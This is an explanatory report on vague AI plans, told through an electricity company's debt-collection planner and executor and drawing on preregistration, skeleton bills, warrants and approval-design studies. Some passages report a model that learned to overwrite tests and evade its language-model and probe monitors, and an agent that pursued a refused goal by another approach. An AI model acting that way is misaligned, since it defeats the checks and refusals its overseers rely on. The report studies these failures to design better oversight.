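Most plans are incomplete for good reasons, so even a fairly accurate detector will raise many false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested models on a mix of 50 SpecGAP cases that contained something worth telling the user and 50 that didn't. GLM-5.3 did best overall. With the graph, it flagged 80 per cent of the cases worth raising and 16 per cent of the others. On FeedbackTrace conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 per cent of the cases worth raising and 84 per cent of the others.

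Suppose a company reviews 1,000 plans, of which 50 leave a harmful choice open. A detector with GLM-5.3's rates would flag 40 of those and 152 of the other 950, so about four in five alarms would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a question the planner can answer in a few seconds. But the alarms would be a bad basis for rejecting plans automatically, and a manager who receives 152 false ones may stop reading them.

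An alarm can still be correct when the planner was honest, because an accidental gap is as dangerous to the household with the ventilator as a deliberate one. Intent matters later, when the company decides whether to trust the planner's other descriptions.

Requiring proof of intent would also make the methods that take less effort nearly useless, because a reviewer cannot tell from a list of vague words or a set of sampled procedures why the planner wrote what it did.

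### Training against a detector

A company with a detector may be tempted to penalise the planner in training whenever the detector flags a description. The planner could then learn to write clearer descriptions, or to leave the same gaps in ways the detector fails to flag.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with cheating instead of vagueness. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the tests. One monitor was a larger language model that read Qwen3-4B's answers, and another was a probe, a small classifier that read Qwen3-4B's internal activity. In most runs, a penalty from either monitor failed to stop the cheating.

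The model learned to cheat in ways that each monitor missed. Under the language-model judge, 29 per cent of its cheating answers had a block of explanation after the code and 21 per cent printed labelled test cases, compared with 5 per cent for each without monitoring. Both features made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating. Against the probe, the model first exploited errors that the probe already made, and later changed its internal activity so that the probe gave lower scores.

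Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors whose only errors were random. At 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, these worked at least as well as real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors gave the model no pattern to learn. With the 90 per cent monitor, cheating earned the model an average of 0.8 points, while honestly trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25.

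Wong and colleagues cite earlier results that support the same conclusion. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for cheating that a monitor detected in its written reasoning could make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the cheating. Drori and colleagues reported in 2026 that something similar may happen when the monitor reads only the model's output. This may apply to plan descriptions, since they are outputs.

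A planner trained against a list of vague words could replace "appropriate" with a vague word that isn't on the list. Penalties based on sampled procedures would be harder to avoid by accident, but the planner might learn phrases that the sampling models turn into mild procedures and the executor turns into harsh ones. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a model similarly learned to steer a frozen model.

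Training against a monitor can help. Wong and colleagues found that monitors suppressed more cheating when they intervened more often or more heavily, but were also more likely to teach the model to evade detection. With more careful designs, they reduced cheating to the level seen before training in some of their tests on medical advice and biographies.

The electricity company should at least keep one detector and a set of invented households out of the planner's training. If the word list stops flagging the plan but the sampled procedures still cut off the household with the ventilator, the planner has learned to avoid the listed words and the plan is as dangerous as before. The company must also avoid using scores on the reserved detector to choose between versions of the planner, because selection alone filled Wahi's contract reviews with keywords that the judge scored highly.

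## What happens when reviewers demand more specific plans?

A manager who finds a gap in the debt plan can refuse to approve the plan until the planner fills the gap. Scientists, legislators and judges have tried this with people, who also describe their plans and later carry them out with less supervision. The best evidence comes from science, because researchers have measured how much latitude study plans leave.

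### Study plans filed in advance

Researchers preregister a study by posting their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a public archive before they see the results. Without such a plan, a psychologist who finds no effect can drop participants with unusual answers or try other statistical tests until an effect appears. Methodologists call these open choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Usually nobody has to approve the plan, but readers can later compare it with the published study.

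*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared two forms for preregistering studies on the same archive. The unstructured form gave little guidance beyond asking whether researchers had already collected or looked at any data. The structured form had 26 questions with detailed instructions, and staff at the Center for Open Science checked that each plan was complete.

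The researchers drew 53 plans of each kind at random, though one structured plan turned out to have been withdrawn by its authors, which left 52. Two coders independently scored each plan on 29 choices, from 0 to 3. Here is how the scale might apply to what the electricity company does when a customer ignores the first reminder:

| Score | Standard | Example from a debt plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing restricts the choice | "Appropriate steps" |
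| 1 | Something restricts it, but not fully | "A second reminder, then a firmer approach" |
| 2 | Only one reading is possible | "A second reminder after 14 days and a phone call after 21" |
| 3 | The same, and the plan rules out anything else | "A second reminder after 14 days, a phone call after 21, and no other step" |

Only the last version clearly protects the household with the ventilator. The one above it specifies the reminder and the call exactly, but an executor could do both on schedule and then cut off the power.

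The median score was 0.81 for plans on the structured form and 0.57 for plans on the unstructured one. Bakker and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every plan in one group with every plan in the other, for a total of 2,756 pairs. With ties counted as half a win for each side, the structured plan scored higher in about 74.5 per cent of pairs and lower in 25.5 per cent. Cliff's delta is the difference between those shares, 0.49. It would be 0 if neither group tended to score higher and 1 if every structured plan beat every unstructured one.

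By convention, a Cliff's delta above 0.474 is a large effect. Cliff's delta measures only how consistently one group scores higher than the other, so it can be large even when both groups score poorly, and here the best plan in the whole sample scored 1.47 out of 3.

The scores for individual choices show where the structured form helped:

| Choice | No restriction, unstructured form | No restriction, structured form | Fully restricted (2 or 3), structured form |
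|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a significant result | 84.9% | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| Which statistical model to use | 37.7% | 1.9% | 32.7% |
| What to do about missing data | 81.1% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| What to do about extreme values | 84.9% | 57.7% | 23.0% |
| Which estimation method and software to use | 96.2% | 90.4% | 3.8% |
| Whether to switch to another main outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The structured form had questions about significance, models, missing data and exclusions, but none about the estimation method or software, and few people volunteered those details. Most people answered the questions it did include, but often with too little detail to determine what they would do. For significance, 88.5 per cent of structured plans scored exactly 1.

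No plan on either form ruled out switching to another main outcome. Bakker and colleagues suggest that researchers may assume an outcome doesn't exist if the plan doesn't mention it. The manager who reads nothing about disconnection makes the same assumption. In a separate article, Marjan Bakker notes that a plan that doesn't mention extreme values could mean that the researchers will keep them all, or that they will decide after seeing the data.

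Researchers chose their own form, so the comparison can't prove that the questions caused the improvement. Those who used the structured form were also competing for $1,000 prizes, and the completeness check may have prompted some of them to add detail. Still, the gains tended to be largest where the form had a specific question, which is hard to explain by motivation alone.

### Counting the promises

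The coders also counted the hypotheses in each plan, and the two counts matched only 14 per cent of the time. This is a bad sign, since the hypothesis is what the study is meant to test.

*Preregistration specificity and adherence* (Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a plan for a gambling study. The plan predicted that a certain kind of scratch-card information would raise people's expectation of winning, their excitement, their urge to gamble and the number of cards they would buy. It listed this as one hypothesis, but a reader could count four. If only excitement rose, the researchers could report either a success or a mostly failed prediction.

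A debt plan that promises to "treat customers fairly and keep them informed" has the same problem on a smaller scale. Bakker suggests numbering each hypothesis and linking it to the measure and analysis that will test it. The company could similarly number the planner's commitments and have the planner state which record would show that the executor had broken each one.

### Whether researchers keep to their plans

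Heirene and colleagues scored 53 gambling-research plans filed between 2017 and 2020. They expected these to be less specific than the structured plans in the earlier study, but the gambling plans scored significantly higher on 12 of the 29 choices. This was partly because members of the team had written 17 of the plans, which averaged 1.27, while the others averaged 0.83. One plan, which two of the researchers had written to do well on this scale, scored 2.64. A nearly complete plan is therefore possible, at least for an author who knows the scoring rules and is trying to score well.

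The team then compared 20 of the plans with the published studies. In 13 cases, the researchers had departed from the plan without saying so. They declared and explained a departure in only four cases.

Each of the 20 comparisons involved 26 questions, or 520 checks in all:

| Result of the check | Number |
|---|---|
| The study followed the plan | 194 |
| It departed from the plan and said so | 13 |
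| It departed from the plan without saying so | 32 |
| Nobody could tell, because the plan, the article or both were too vague | 211 |
| The question didn't apply | 70 |

The 211 unanswerable checks are the most worrying result here. In 190 of them, the plan was at least part of the reason. If those plans had been more specific, some of the 211 checks would have moved into the first row and others into the third, so the count of undeclared departures could have risen without anyone behaving worse. A company that starts to demand detailed debt plans should expect the same effect. Recorded violations may rise in the first month only because the auditor can now detect them.

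A longer form helps more. Spitzer, Kroeger and Mueller (2025), in *Restriction of researcher degrees of freedom through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative (PRP-QUANT)*, found that 103 plans written on an extensive psychology template restricted researchers' choices significantly more than the 52 structured plans from Bakker and colleagues' sample. In the final results, published in 2026, the 29 plans that had gone through peer review were also more restrictive than the 74 that hadn't. But 14 of 19 published studies based on such plans (74 per cent) contained undeclared departures. The figure for the gambling studies was 65 per cent, but the difference means very little with samples this small.

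*Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, found in a sample of 300 psychology studies that fuller templates produced more usable plans, but plans did not improve over time and authors rarely discussed their departures from them.

It is also unclear how much this improves the science. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that had no such plan. The researchers expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors. They found none of these differences, although the preregistered studies more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed. Earlier research had found smaller effects in preregistered studies, so the question is still open. Similarly, the electricity company's plans could become much more specific while just as many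 households lose power.

### Laws with the substance left out

The British Parliament sometimes approves bills that are almost as vague as "take appropriate steps". These are called skeleton bills, and they contain so little of the intended policy that ministers effectively decide it later, through regulations.

According to the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?* (2021), the problem is that Parliament examines regulations far less closely than bills. Both Houses debate a bill in several stages, go through it line by line and can amend it. Each House debates a regulation at most once and, with very few exceptions, cannot amend it. Members must accept or reject it whole, and they almost never reject it. The committee counted only five regulations on which the Lords had defeated the government since 1968.

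A manager who approves a vague debt plan may face a similar choice. Before approval, she could have ruled out disconnection and kept the letters, but once the executor has started, she may only be able to stop the whole campaign.

The committee accepted that Parliament has to delegate, since it could not debate every technical detail or pass a new law each time one changed. It wanted the main points of policy in the bill, with only the detailed implementation left to ministers. It said a government that introduces a skeleton bill should declare this, justify it in full, and explain what limits the powers. The committee also wanted time, in exceptional cases, to question a minister before the first general debate.

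Two of its other complaints apply to AI plans. Some laws let ministers pass their powers on to other bodies, as an executor might hand part of its job to another agent the manager has never heard of. Others let ministers make what is effectively law through "guidance" or "protocols", which Parliament may never examine. A debt plan that promises to act "in line with the collections policy" has the same problem if someone can rewrite the policy after the manager approves the plan.

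The report didn't end the practice. In a January 2022 debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 6th January 2022* (2022), one peer warned that the country was "sleepwalking" into rule by diktat. The Lords debated the report a year later. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 12th January 2023* (2023) records the committee's chair, Lord Blencathra, calling it and a companion report from a second committee unprecedented. In a public lecture in October 2024, Attorney General Richard Hermer criticised excessive reliance on skeleton legislation. That month, the committee objected that his own government's Product Regulation and Metrology Bill was skeleton legislation. The bill became law in 2025 after amendments.

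When a government declares to Parliament that a bill is a skeleton, it can still offer a weak justification and win the vote if it has a comfortable majority. The declaration is therefore a remedy only if reviewers are willing to reject the bill.

### Search warrants

In principle, American judges must refuse vague requests for search warrants, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to specifically describe the place officers will search and the things they will seize. The framers wanted to prevent general warrants, which had let British officials search wherever they liked.

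The Supreme Court gave the rule its strictest wording in *Marron v. United States* (1927). Federal agents with a warrant to seize alcohol and equipment for making it had also taken a ledger and some household bills from an illegal bar in San Francisco. The Court wrote that, as to what officers may take, "nothing is left to the discretion of the officer executing the warrant". The warrant did not mention a ledger, so it could not justify taking one. But the Court let the prosecution use the ledger because the agents had lawfully arrested the man in charge, and the arrest allowed them to seize things used in the crime. Even a very narrow plan does little to limit an executor that has another source of authority.

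Reviewers can approve a form even when a required field contains the wrong information, as happened in *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004). A federal agent wanted to search a ranch for illegal weapons. He listed the weapons in his application, but on the warrant form he described the house in the space meant for the things to be seized. A magistrate signed the warrant. The Supreme Court held it plainly invalid, even though the application had been specific, because the warrant neither repeated the list nor properly referred to it. A busy manager could just as easily approve a debt plan whose "safeguards" field describes the customer database instead of any safeguards.

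Courts don't require every warrant to be exhaustive. In *Andresen v. Maryland* (1976), the warrant listed many documents for the police to look for in a suspected property fraud, then added a phrase covering other evidence of crime "at this [time] unknown". The Supreme Court upheld the warrant by reading the phrase as limited to that fraud. A manager might likewise read "and other appropriate steps" to mean steps like letters and calls. But unlike a court's reading, which binds the police, hers binds nobody unless she writes it into the plan.

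Digital data makes the rule hard to apply because a relevant file could be anywhere on a computer and have any name. Federal procedure therefore lets officers copy a whole device and search it later. In the *Comprehensive Drug Testing* case, agents had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten baseball players but took the results of hundreds. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld orders to return the other players' records and warned against letting every search of electronic data become a general one.

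Other courts have been more tolerant. In 2017, another appeals court upheld a warrant to search the entire laptop of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, because the warrant named the suspected crimes and tied the search to evidence of them. Judges can also limit a warrant by date or type of file. None of these limits requires officers to know in advance where the evidence is, so they are a useful model for planners that can't foresee every step. The debt planner may not know which customers will ignore a reminder, but it can restrict the executor to undisputed bills more than 90 days late.

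### A form for AI plans

The simplest thing to borrow is a required field for each choice that could change the manager's verdict. The preregistration results suggest that planners will leave fewer of these fields blank but will often fill them in only partly. The form should therefore also set a standard for the answers, such as requiring that two people who read an answer separately predict the same treatment for the same invented household.

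Someone other than the planner should write the questions, starting from the ways customers could get hurt. Bakker and colleagues took their 29 choices from an existing checklist of ways researchers can go wrong, and the form was weakest on the items it left out. If a debt form has no question about selling the debt, probably few planners will mention it.

The form should also require the planner to state what the plan excludes. Bakker suggests checkboxes, such as one confirming that researchers will use no other procedure for removing extreme values. The company could go further and adopt a general rule that the executor may do only what the description lists. In the example with ten refinements, a plan that listed letters, calls to the customer's home and instalments would then permit the eight mild ones but not the two harsh ones. The rule would exclude disconnection even if the planner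 didn't mention it and the manager didn't think of it.

Some choices must stay open. For those, the company can copy the skeleton-bill declaration and ask for a reason and a limit:

| Open choice | Reason | Limit | Manager's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of instalments | Depends on income, which customers will give in their replies | At most 5% of monthly income | Approve |
| Dates of phone calls | Depends on how many staff are at work | Two calls per customer, on weekdays | Approve |
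| What happens to customers who never reply | "To preserve flexibility" | None | Send back |

A good reason for leaving a choice open identifies something the planner doesn't know yet and explains when the executor will find out. Flexibility is a poor reason because it applies to every open choice. Similarly, the Lords Constitution Committee called broad or vague ministerial powers unacceptable when the government wanted them for convenience or flexibility, according to Local Government Lawyer.

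The manager can also check any reasons the plan gives for leaving out details. An omission can't be false, but "we do not yet know which households depend on medical equipment" is false if the company has a register of those households.

### Speed, volume and consequences

People resist long forms because they take time. Heirene and colleagues needed about an hour per person to score one plan, so having two people score 1,000 plans would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. A language model can fill in or score a form in about a minute, which removes most of this objection. But a planner can then answer 200 questions in 80 pages, and the manager still has only an afternoon to review them, so the form should put the few answers that could change her verdict on the first page.

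Scientists learn to exploit loopholes in a form at different rates and in different ways. But thousands of AI plans may come from copies of one model, so a badly worded question can get the same evasive answer in all of them. Fixing that question also improves all of them at once.

AI planners also lack most of the reasons people have to keep their word. A scientist who hides a departure from a stated plan risks embarrassment in front of colleagues. If the police exceed a warrant, a defence lawyer can ask the court to exclude the evidence. An AI planner has no career to protect, and a household whose power goes off overnight has no lawyer to challenge what the planner did.

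The company can imitate the courts' penalty through the planner's reward. If neither the planner nor the executor gets credit for money recovered by unlisted steps, they gain nothing by disconnecting people the plan doesn't cover. But someone still has to find out how the executor recovered the money. The company would also have to withhold credit for steps that a vague phrase might cover, or the planner would benefit from writing "appropriate steps" again.

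### What detailed plans cost

A rule that forbids everything unlisted will sometimes forbid something kind. If a plan allows only letters and phone calls, and a blind customer asks for a visit because she can't read the letters, the executor would have to refuse or break the plan. Some researchers have a similar worry about preregistration. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 54 per cent of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried about losing flexibility, though only 18 per cent of all respondents named it as a drawback.

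A planner that doesn't know how many customers will reply may also invent a number if the form requires one, so the form should accept "unknown", along with a range and the date when the company will know.

Formulaic answers are harder to prevent. The structured preregistration form prompted people to mention blinding, which means concealing from participants or experimenters who gets which treatment. Many answered only that it didn't apply or that there was none, which may have been true but gave readers little information. A planner trained on approval could learn that "not applicable" gets through review and use it for medical households too. Requiring a reason for each "not applicable" would help, and so would occasionally checking one against the company's records.

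Heavy penalties for departing from a plan can discourage honest reporting. Heirene and colleagues note that researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as a better statistical test or a reviewer's request. Yet in the survey, 45 per cent of those without experience of preregistration feared that departing from a plan would make their study less credible, and 17 per cent of those with experience said this had happened to them. This gives researchers a reason not to disclose departures, and an AI planner that loses reward for every departure it declares has the same reason. The planner could also avoid the penalty by committing to less in its next plan.

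The amount of detail should therefore depend on what could go wrong. *The long horizon of animal study preregistration* recommends matching the depth of a plan to the kind of study, so that the form doesn't become a "bureaucratic exercise". The template that Spitzer and colleagues studied now marks a minimum set of questions that everyone should answer, and strongly recommends answering the rest where they apply (Leibniz Institute for Psychology, *PRP-QUANT Template V4*). For the debt plan, the minimum would include disconnection, the sale of debts, contact with employers and the treatment of medical households, while harmless details such as the colour of the envelopes could be left to the executor.

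## When should a choice return for approval during execution?

A limit such as "two calls per customer, on weekdays" lets the manager leave a harmless choice open, but it is less useful when a choice could hurt someone and depends on facts nobody has yet. When she approves the debt plan, she can't know which households will ignore two reminders, or why. The plan can say, "If a customer has not replied after two reminders, stop and ask before doing anything else." That lets her approve the letters and calls now and decide about disconnection when she can see which households it would affect.

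*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems that pause an agent during its work so that a person can approve something. One of them, the coding agent Devin, stops for approval of its plan and again when it submits its code changes. The difficulty is choosing where to stop, because a person who had to approve every step might as well do the work themselves.

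### When a question is worth the interruption

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out if it acted now, and how well its best action would turn out on average if it first heard the answer to a question. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if

value with the answer − value without it > cost of the interruption.

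Suppose the executor is about to disconnect a household that has ignored two reminders, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance that someone there depends on medical equipment. Disconnection scores −100 for the harm done if someone does, and +1 for the money the company recovers if no one does. Sending another letter scores 0.

Without an answer, disconnecting the household is worth 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.495 points, so it is better than sending the letter. If the executor asks and the manager finds out who lives there, the company disconnects the household only when that is safe, which is worth 0.995 points on average. Asking therefore adds 0.5 points, so the executor should ask if an interruption subtracts 0.1 points. With that deduction, it should ask whenever the chance of medical equipment is between 0.1 and 90 per cent, and above that it should send the letter without asking.

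Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and shopping. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, ignores that a wrong diagnosis matters more than a wrong guess about an animal.

The rule can fail badly if the executor supplies the numbers. If it estimates a 0.05 per cent chance that the household has medical equipment, the question is worth only 0.05 points, so the executor disconnects the household without asking. An executor that values only recovered money would never ask, because no answer could make it prefer sending a letter to disconnecting the household. The manager should therefore do the calculation herself when she approves the plan, and list the choices that must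 come back to her.

### How models decide whether to ask

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested models' own judgment about when to ask. Each of 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model picks one of four responses:

- Act now.
- Ask for permission.
- Request a missing fact.
- Refuse.

Asking for permission is different from asking for a fact. An executor might ask "Which Mrs Jones do you mean?" to learn a fact, but even if it knew everything about her, it could still need to ask "May I disconnect Mrs Jones?"

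The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Ten models judged every scenario five times. The table shows how each feature changed the share of trials in which they chose to act:

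| Change within the pair | Effect on how often models acted |
|---|---|
| The user no longer asked for the action | Fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points |
| Nobody could undo the action | Fell by 16.7 to 63.3 points |
| A mistake would cost more | Fell by 0 to 65 points |
| Other people would see the result | Between a fall of 16.7 points and a rise of 1.7 |

The figures for reversibility and cost are rough, because 13 of those 24 pairs turned out to change something else as well.

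Models held back most reliably when nobody had asked for the action. A vague plan weakens this restraint because an executor can read "take appropriate steps to recover what they owe" as a request for disconnection. The executor would then have to hold back because disconnection is dangerous or hard to undo, but some models barely responded to either feature.

The models' decisions also depended on how Pochampally presented the choice. The models judged 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, including a menu of options, the same menu in a different order, and an open question. Changing the format changed how often Claude Opus 4.8 acted by at most 4.2 percentage points, and how often GPT-OSS-20B acted by as much as 52.5 points. A company that tested its executor with a menu could therefore misjudge how often the executor would ask in another format.

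Every model also asked less often when it did the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgments, but ended only 4.2 per cent of the tasks with a question. The tasks differed from the judgments in several ways, including that they didn't mention permission, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop.

Models did much better when a written rule settled whether to ask. In such cases, three models made the right decision 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The cases were mostly synthetic and fairly easy, but the results suggest that "ask before any disconnection" will work better than "ask when appropriate".

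A good question also needs a clear answer. When a model simply asked for permission and Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action", the model went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When a model asked about timing, the same reply led it to act only a third of the time.

### What agents lose when information is missing

An executor may also fail to notice that it has reached an open choice. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two pieces of information from long tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. They ran agents with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, who knew what was missing. These are the results for 100 tasks that involve using various software tools, where success means completing the task in at least one of three attempts:

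| Model | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, but the agent could ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three models scored 100 per cent with full instructions because the researchers kept only tasks that those three could complete. Asking questions recovered between 43 and 67 per cent of the score each model had lost. More questions didn't always help. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run but gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

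Pu and colleagues then varied what Sonnet 4.5's instructions said about how willing the user was to be interrupted. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when the user was described as sitting with it and waiting to answer, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The gain from asking, measured by partial progress on the tasks, fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points. So a manager who tells the executor not to bother her with details may halve the number of questions, but she will also lose some she needed.

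They also noticed that replacing information with vague words could be worse than deleting it. Agents that read "the file" or "an appropriate color" often made a confident but wrong assumption, while missing information could prompt them to ask. By this reasoning, a debt plan that doesn't mention customers who never reply may be safer than one that includes "appropriate steps" for them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found a more complicated pattern. They wrote seven versions of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), with three attempts each, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to the rules of the complete version, and counted a success only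 if it did both:

| Version | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
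| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. The last column assumes that an answer would have raised a run's chance of success to the level of the complete version.

For goals, the estimates match what Pu and colleagues observed. A missing goal did more damage than an ambiguous one, but agents would have gained so much from answers to their questions that they would have ended up with better results than when the goal was ambiguous. For constraints, the estimates show the opposite. An agent can finish the job without ever learning that a constraint was missing, whereas a missing goal leaves it stuck and gives it a reason to ask.

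Nobody had told the agents the missing rules, and the researchers had supplied tools that made the rules easy to break, so the agents weren't disobedient. But the sentence about medical equipment is also a constraint. An executor that lacks it can recover the money, cut off the household with the ventilator and report a complete success. A plan shouldn't depend on the executor noticing such a gap.

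### Tracing each action back to the plan

A separate program can check each action before it happens. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built one called ProvenanceGuard, which requires every consequential action to have a traceable basis in the user's request or in what the agent has since found out. It uses a language model to make three checks, and blocks the action if any of them fails:

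1. The tool must suit the task. If the user says "request $30 from Daniel", a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. The details must come from somewhere. If the agent enters $300, nothing in the request supports the figure.
3. The request must point to only one action. If the user says "handle it" about an unpaid parking ticket, the agent could pay the ticket, contest it or ask what to do, so paying it fails.

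The model that makes the third check doesn't see the proposed action, because it might otherwise find reasons to justify it.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a model whether an action matched the user's intent, and averaged the results over 11 models. On 148 runs that contained a mistaken action, mostly because the request was incomplete, the simple question missed 44.3 per cent and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1 per cent. On 62 mistaken runs from a broader set of office tasks, the simple question missed 32.4 per cent and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7 per cent. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted 13.0 per cent of the successful office runs, compared with 31.2 per cent for the simple question. On four commercial models, it cost about a cent per case.

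The phrase "appropriate steps" shows why the third check is necessary. Suppose the executor proposes to disconnect account 5512. The action passes the first two checks because disconnection is a way to recover a debt, so the tool suits the task, and the account number comes from the list of overdue customers. Selling the debt or phoning the customer's employer would also pass, because any refinement of the approved sentence can be traced back to it.

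The third check would block the disconnection because a letter or a phone call would also fit the plan, but it would block the letter for the same reason. In the earlier example, all ten refinements trace back to "appropriate steps" and none is the only possible reading, so the manager would have to approve every step until she replaced that phrase. The check can show that a plan is too vague, but she would have to choose the more specific wording, such as "send a second reminder after 14 days".

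ProvenanceGuard doesn't check text that the agent composes, so a reminder letter that threatened prison could pass. It also checks the tool against the agent's own stated goal for that step. If the agent has already decided to disconnect everyone who ignored two reminders, disconnection would match that goal. The electricity company would do better to trace each action to the words the manager approved.

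### Taking the decision away from the executor

If the executor decides which choices are still open, it can avoid asking for approval by treating a choice as already settled. It may do this by mistake, or because its reward depends on how much money it recovers. The company can instead make the software that controls the power supply refuse to disconnect anyone without a separate approval.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to one action and to the circumstances at the time of approval. If the target, the amount, the plan or the relevant records change, the approval lapses. For example, approval to pay an invoice lapses if the company later blocks the vendor. Permission given on Tuesday to disconnect a household would lapse if the household joined the medical register on Wednesday, whether or not the executor noticed. But someone must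 first connect the register to the system, which can't respond to changes in records it doesn't check.

A refusal should also cover the result, not just one way of achieving it. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests from an agent, which then carried on with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary. If the manager refuses to let the executor disconnect a household, the executor shouldn't be able to ask a contractor to do it instead.

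### Approval without reading

Asking for approval more often doesn't protect anyone if the manager approves every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests. Most of these are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

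The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, a very large difference.

Many people stop reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found automatic approval in 80 of 290 incident reports. In 31 of the 290, including some of those 80, the approval request was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect. A manager would understand "cut off the power at 14 Mill Lane tonight" but not "set account 5512 to status 4".

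Suppose 400 households ignore both reminders, and two of those households depend on medical equipment. If the manager gets 400 separate requests and catches dangerous ones 5 per cent of the time, as the tired testers did, she will miss both households about nine times in ten. If software first checks the list against the medical register, it can send her only the requests for those two households.

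Some evidence suggests that agents can ask far fewer questions without doing much worse. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight models to between one and three questions per customer-service task. They estimated that this reduced the burden on simulated users by 36 to 73 per cent, while the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of their task scores. Confirmations that the company's policy required didn't count towards the limit. A debt plan should make the same exception, or the executor could use its last question on the date of a phone call and be unable to ask about a disconnection.

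But asking users for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they will decide more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

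The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but about 60 per cent of the excessive actions went ahead, compared with about 40 per cent in the group that reviewed everything. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why these people were more permissive.

The manager should therefore use "never" for any choice she would always refuse. If she would never approve disconnecting a household on the medical register, asking her each time only adds the risk that she approves one by accident.

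People may pay more attention to plans than to requests made during execution. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them and 3 per cent of its requests to act. The gap may instead arise because plans need correcting more often, but it is still a reason to settle as much as possible in the plan and ask later only about choices that depend on new facts.

### The cost of waiting

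An agent can ask a question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at different points in a task. On one benchmark, agents succeeded 78 per cent of the time if they learned the true goal a tenth of the way through, 44 per cent if they learned it halfway through, and 40 per cent if they never learned it. Information about which data to use stayed helpful for longer, but agents that received it near the end did worse than those that never received it.

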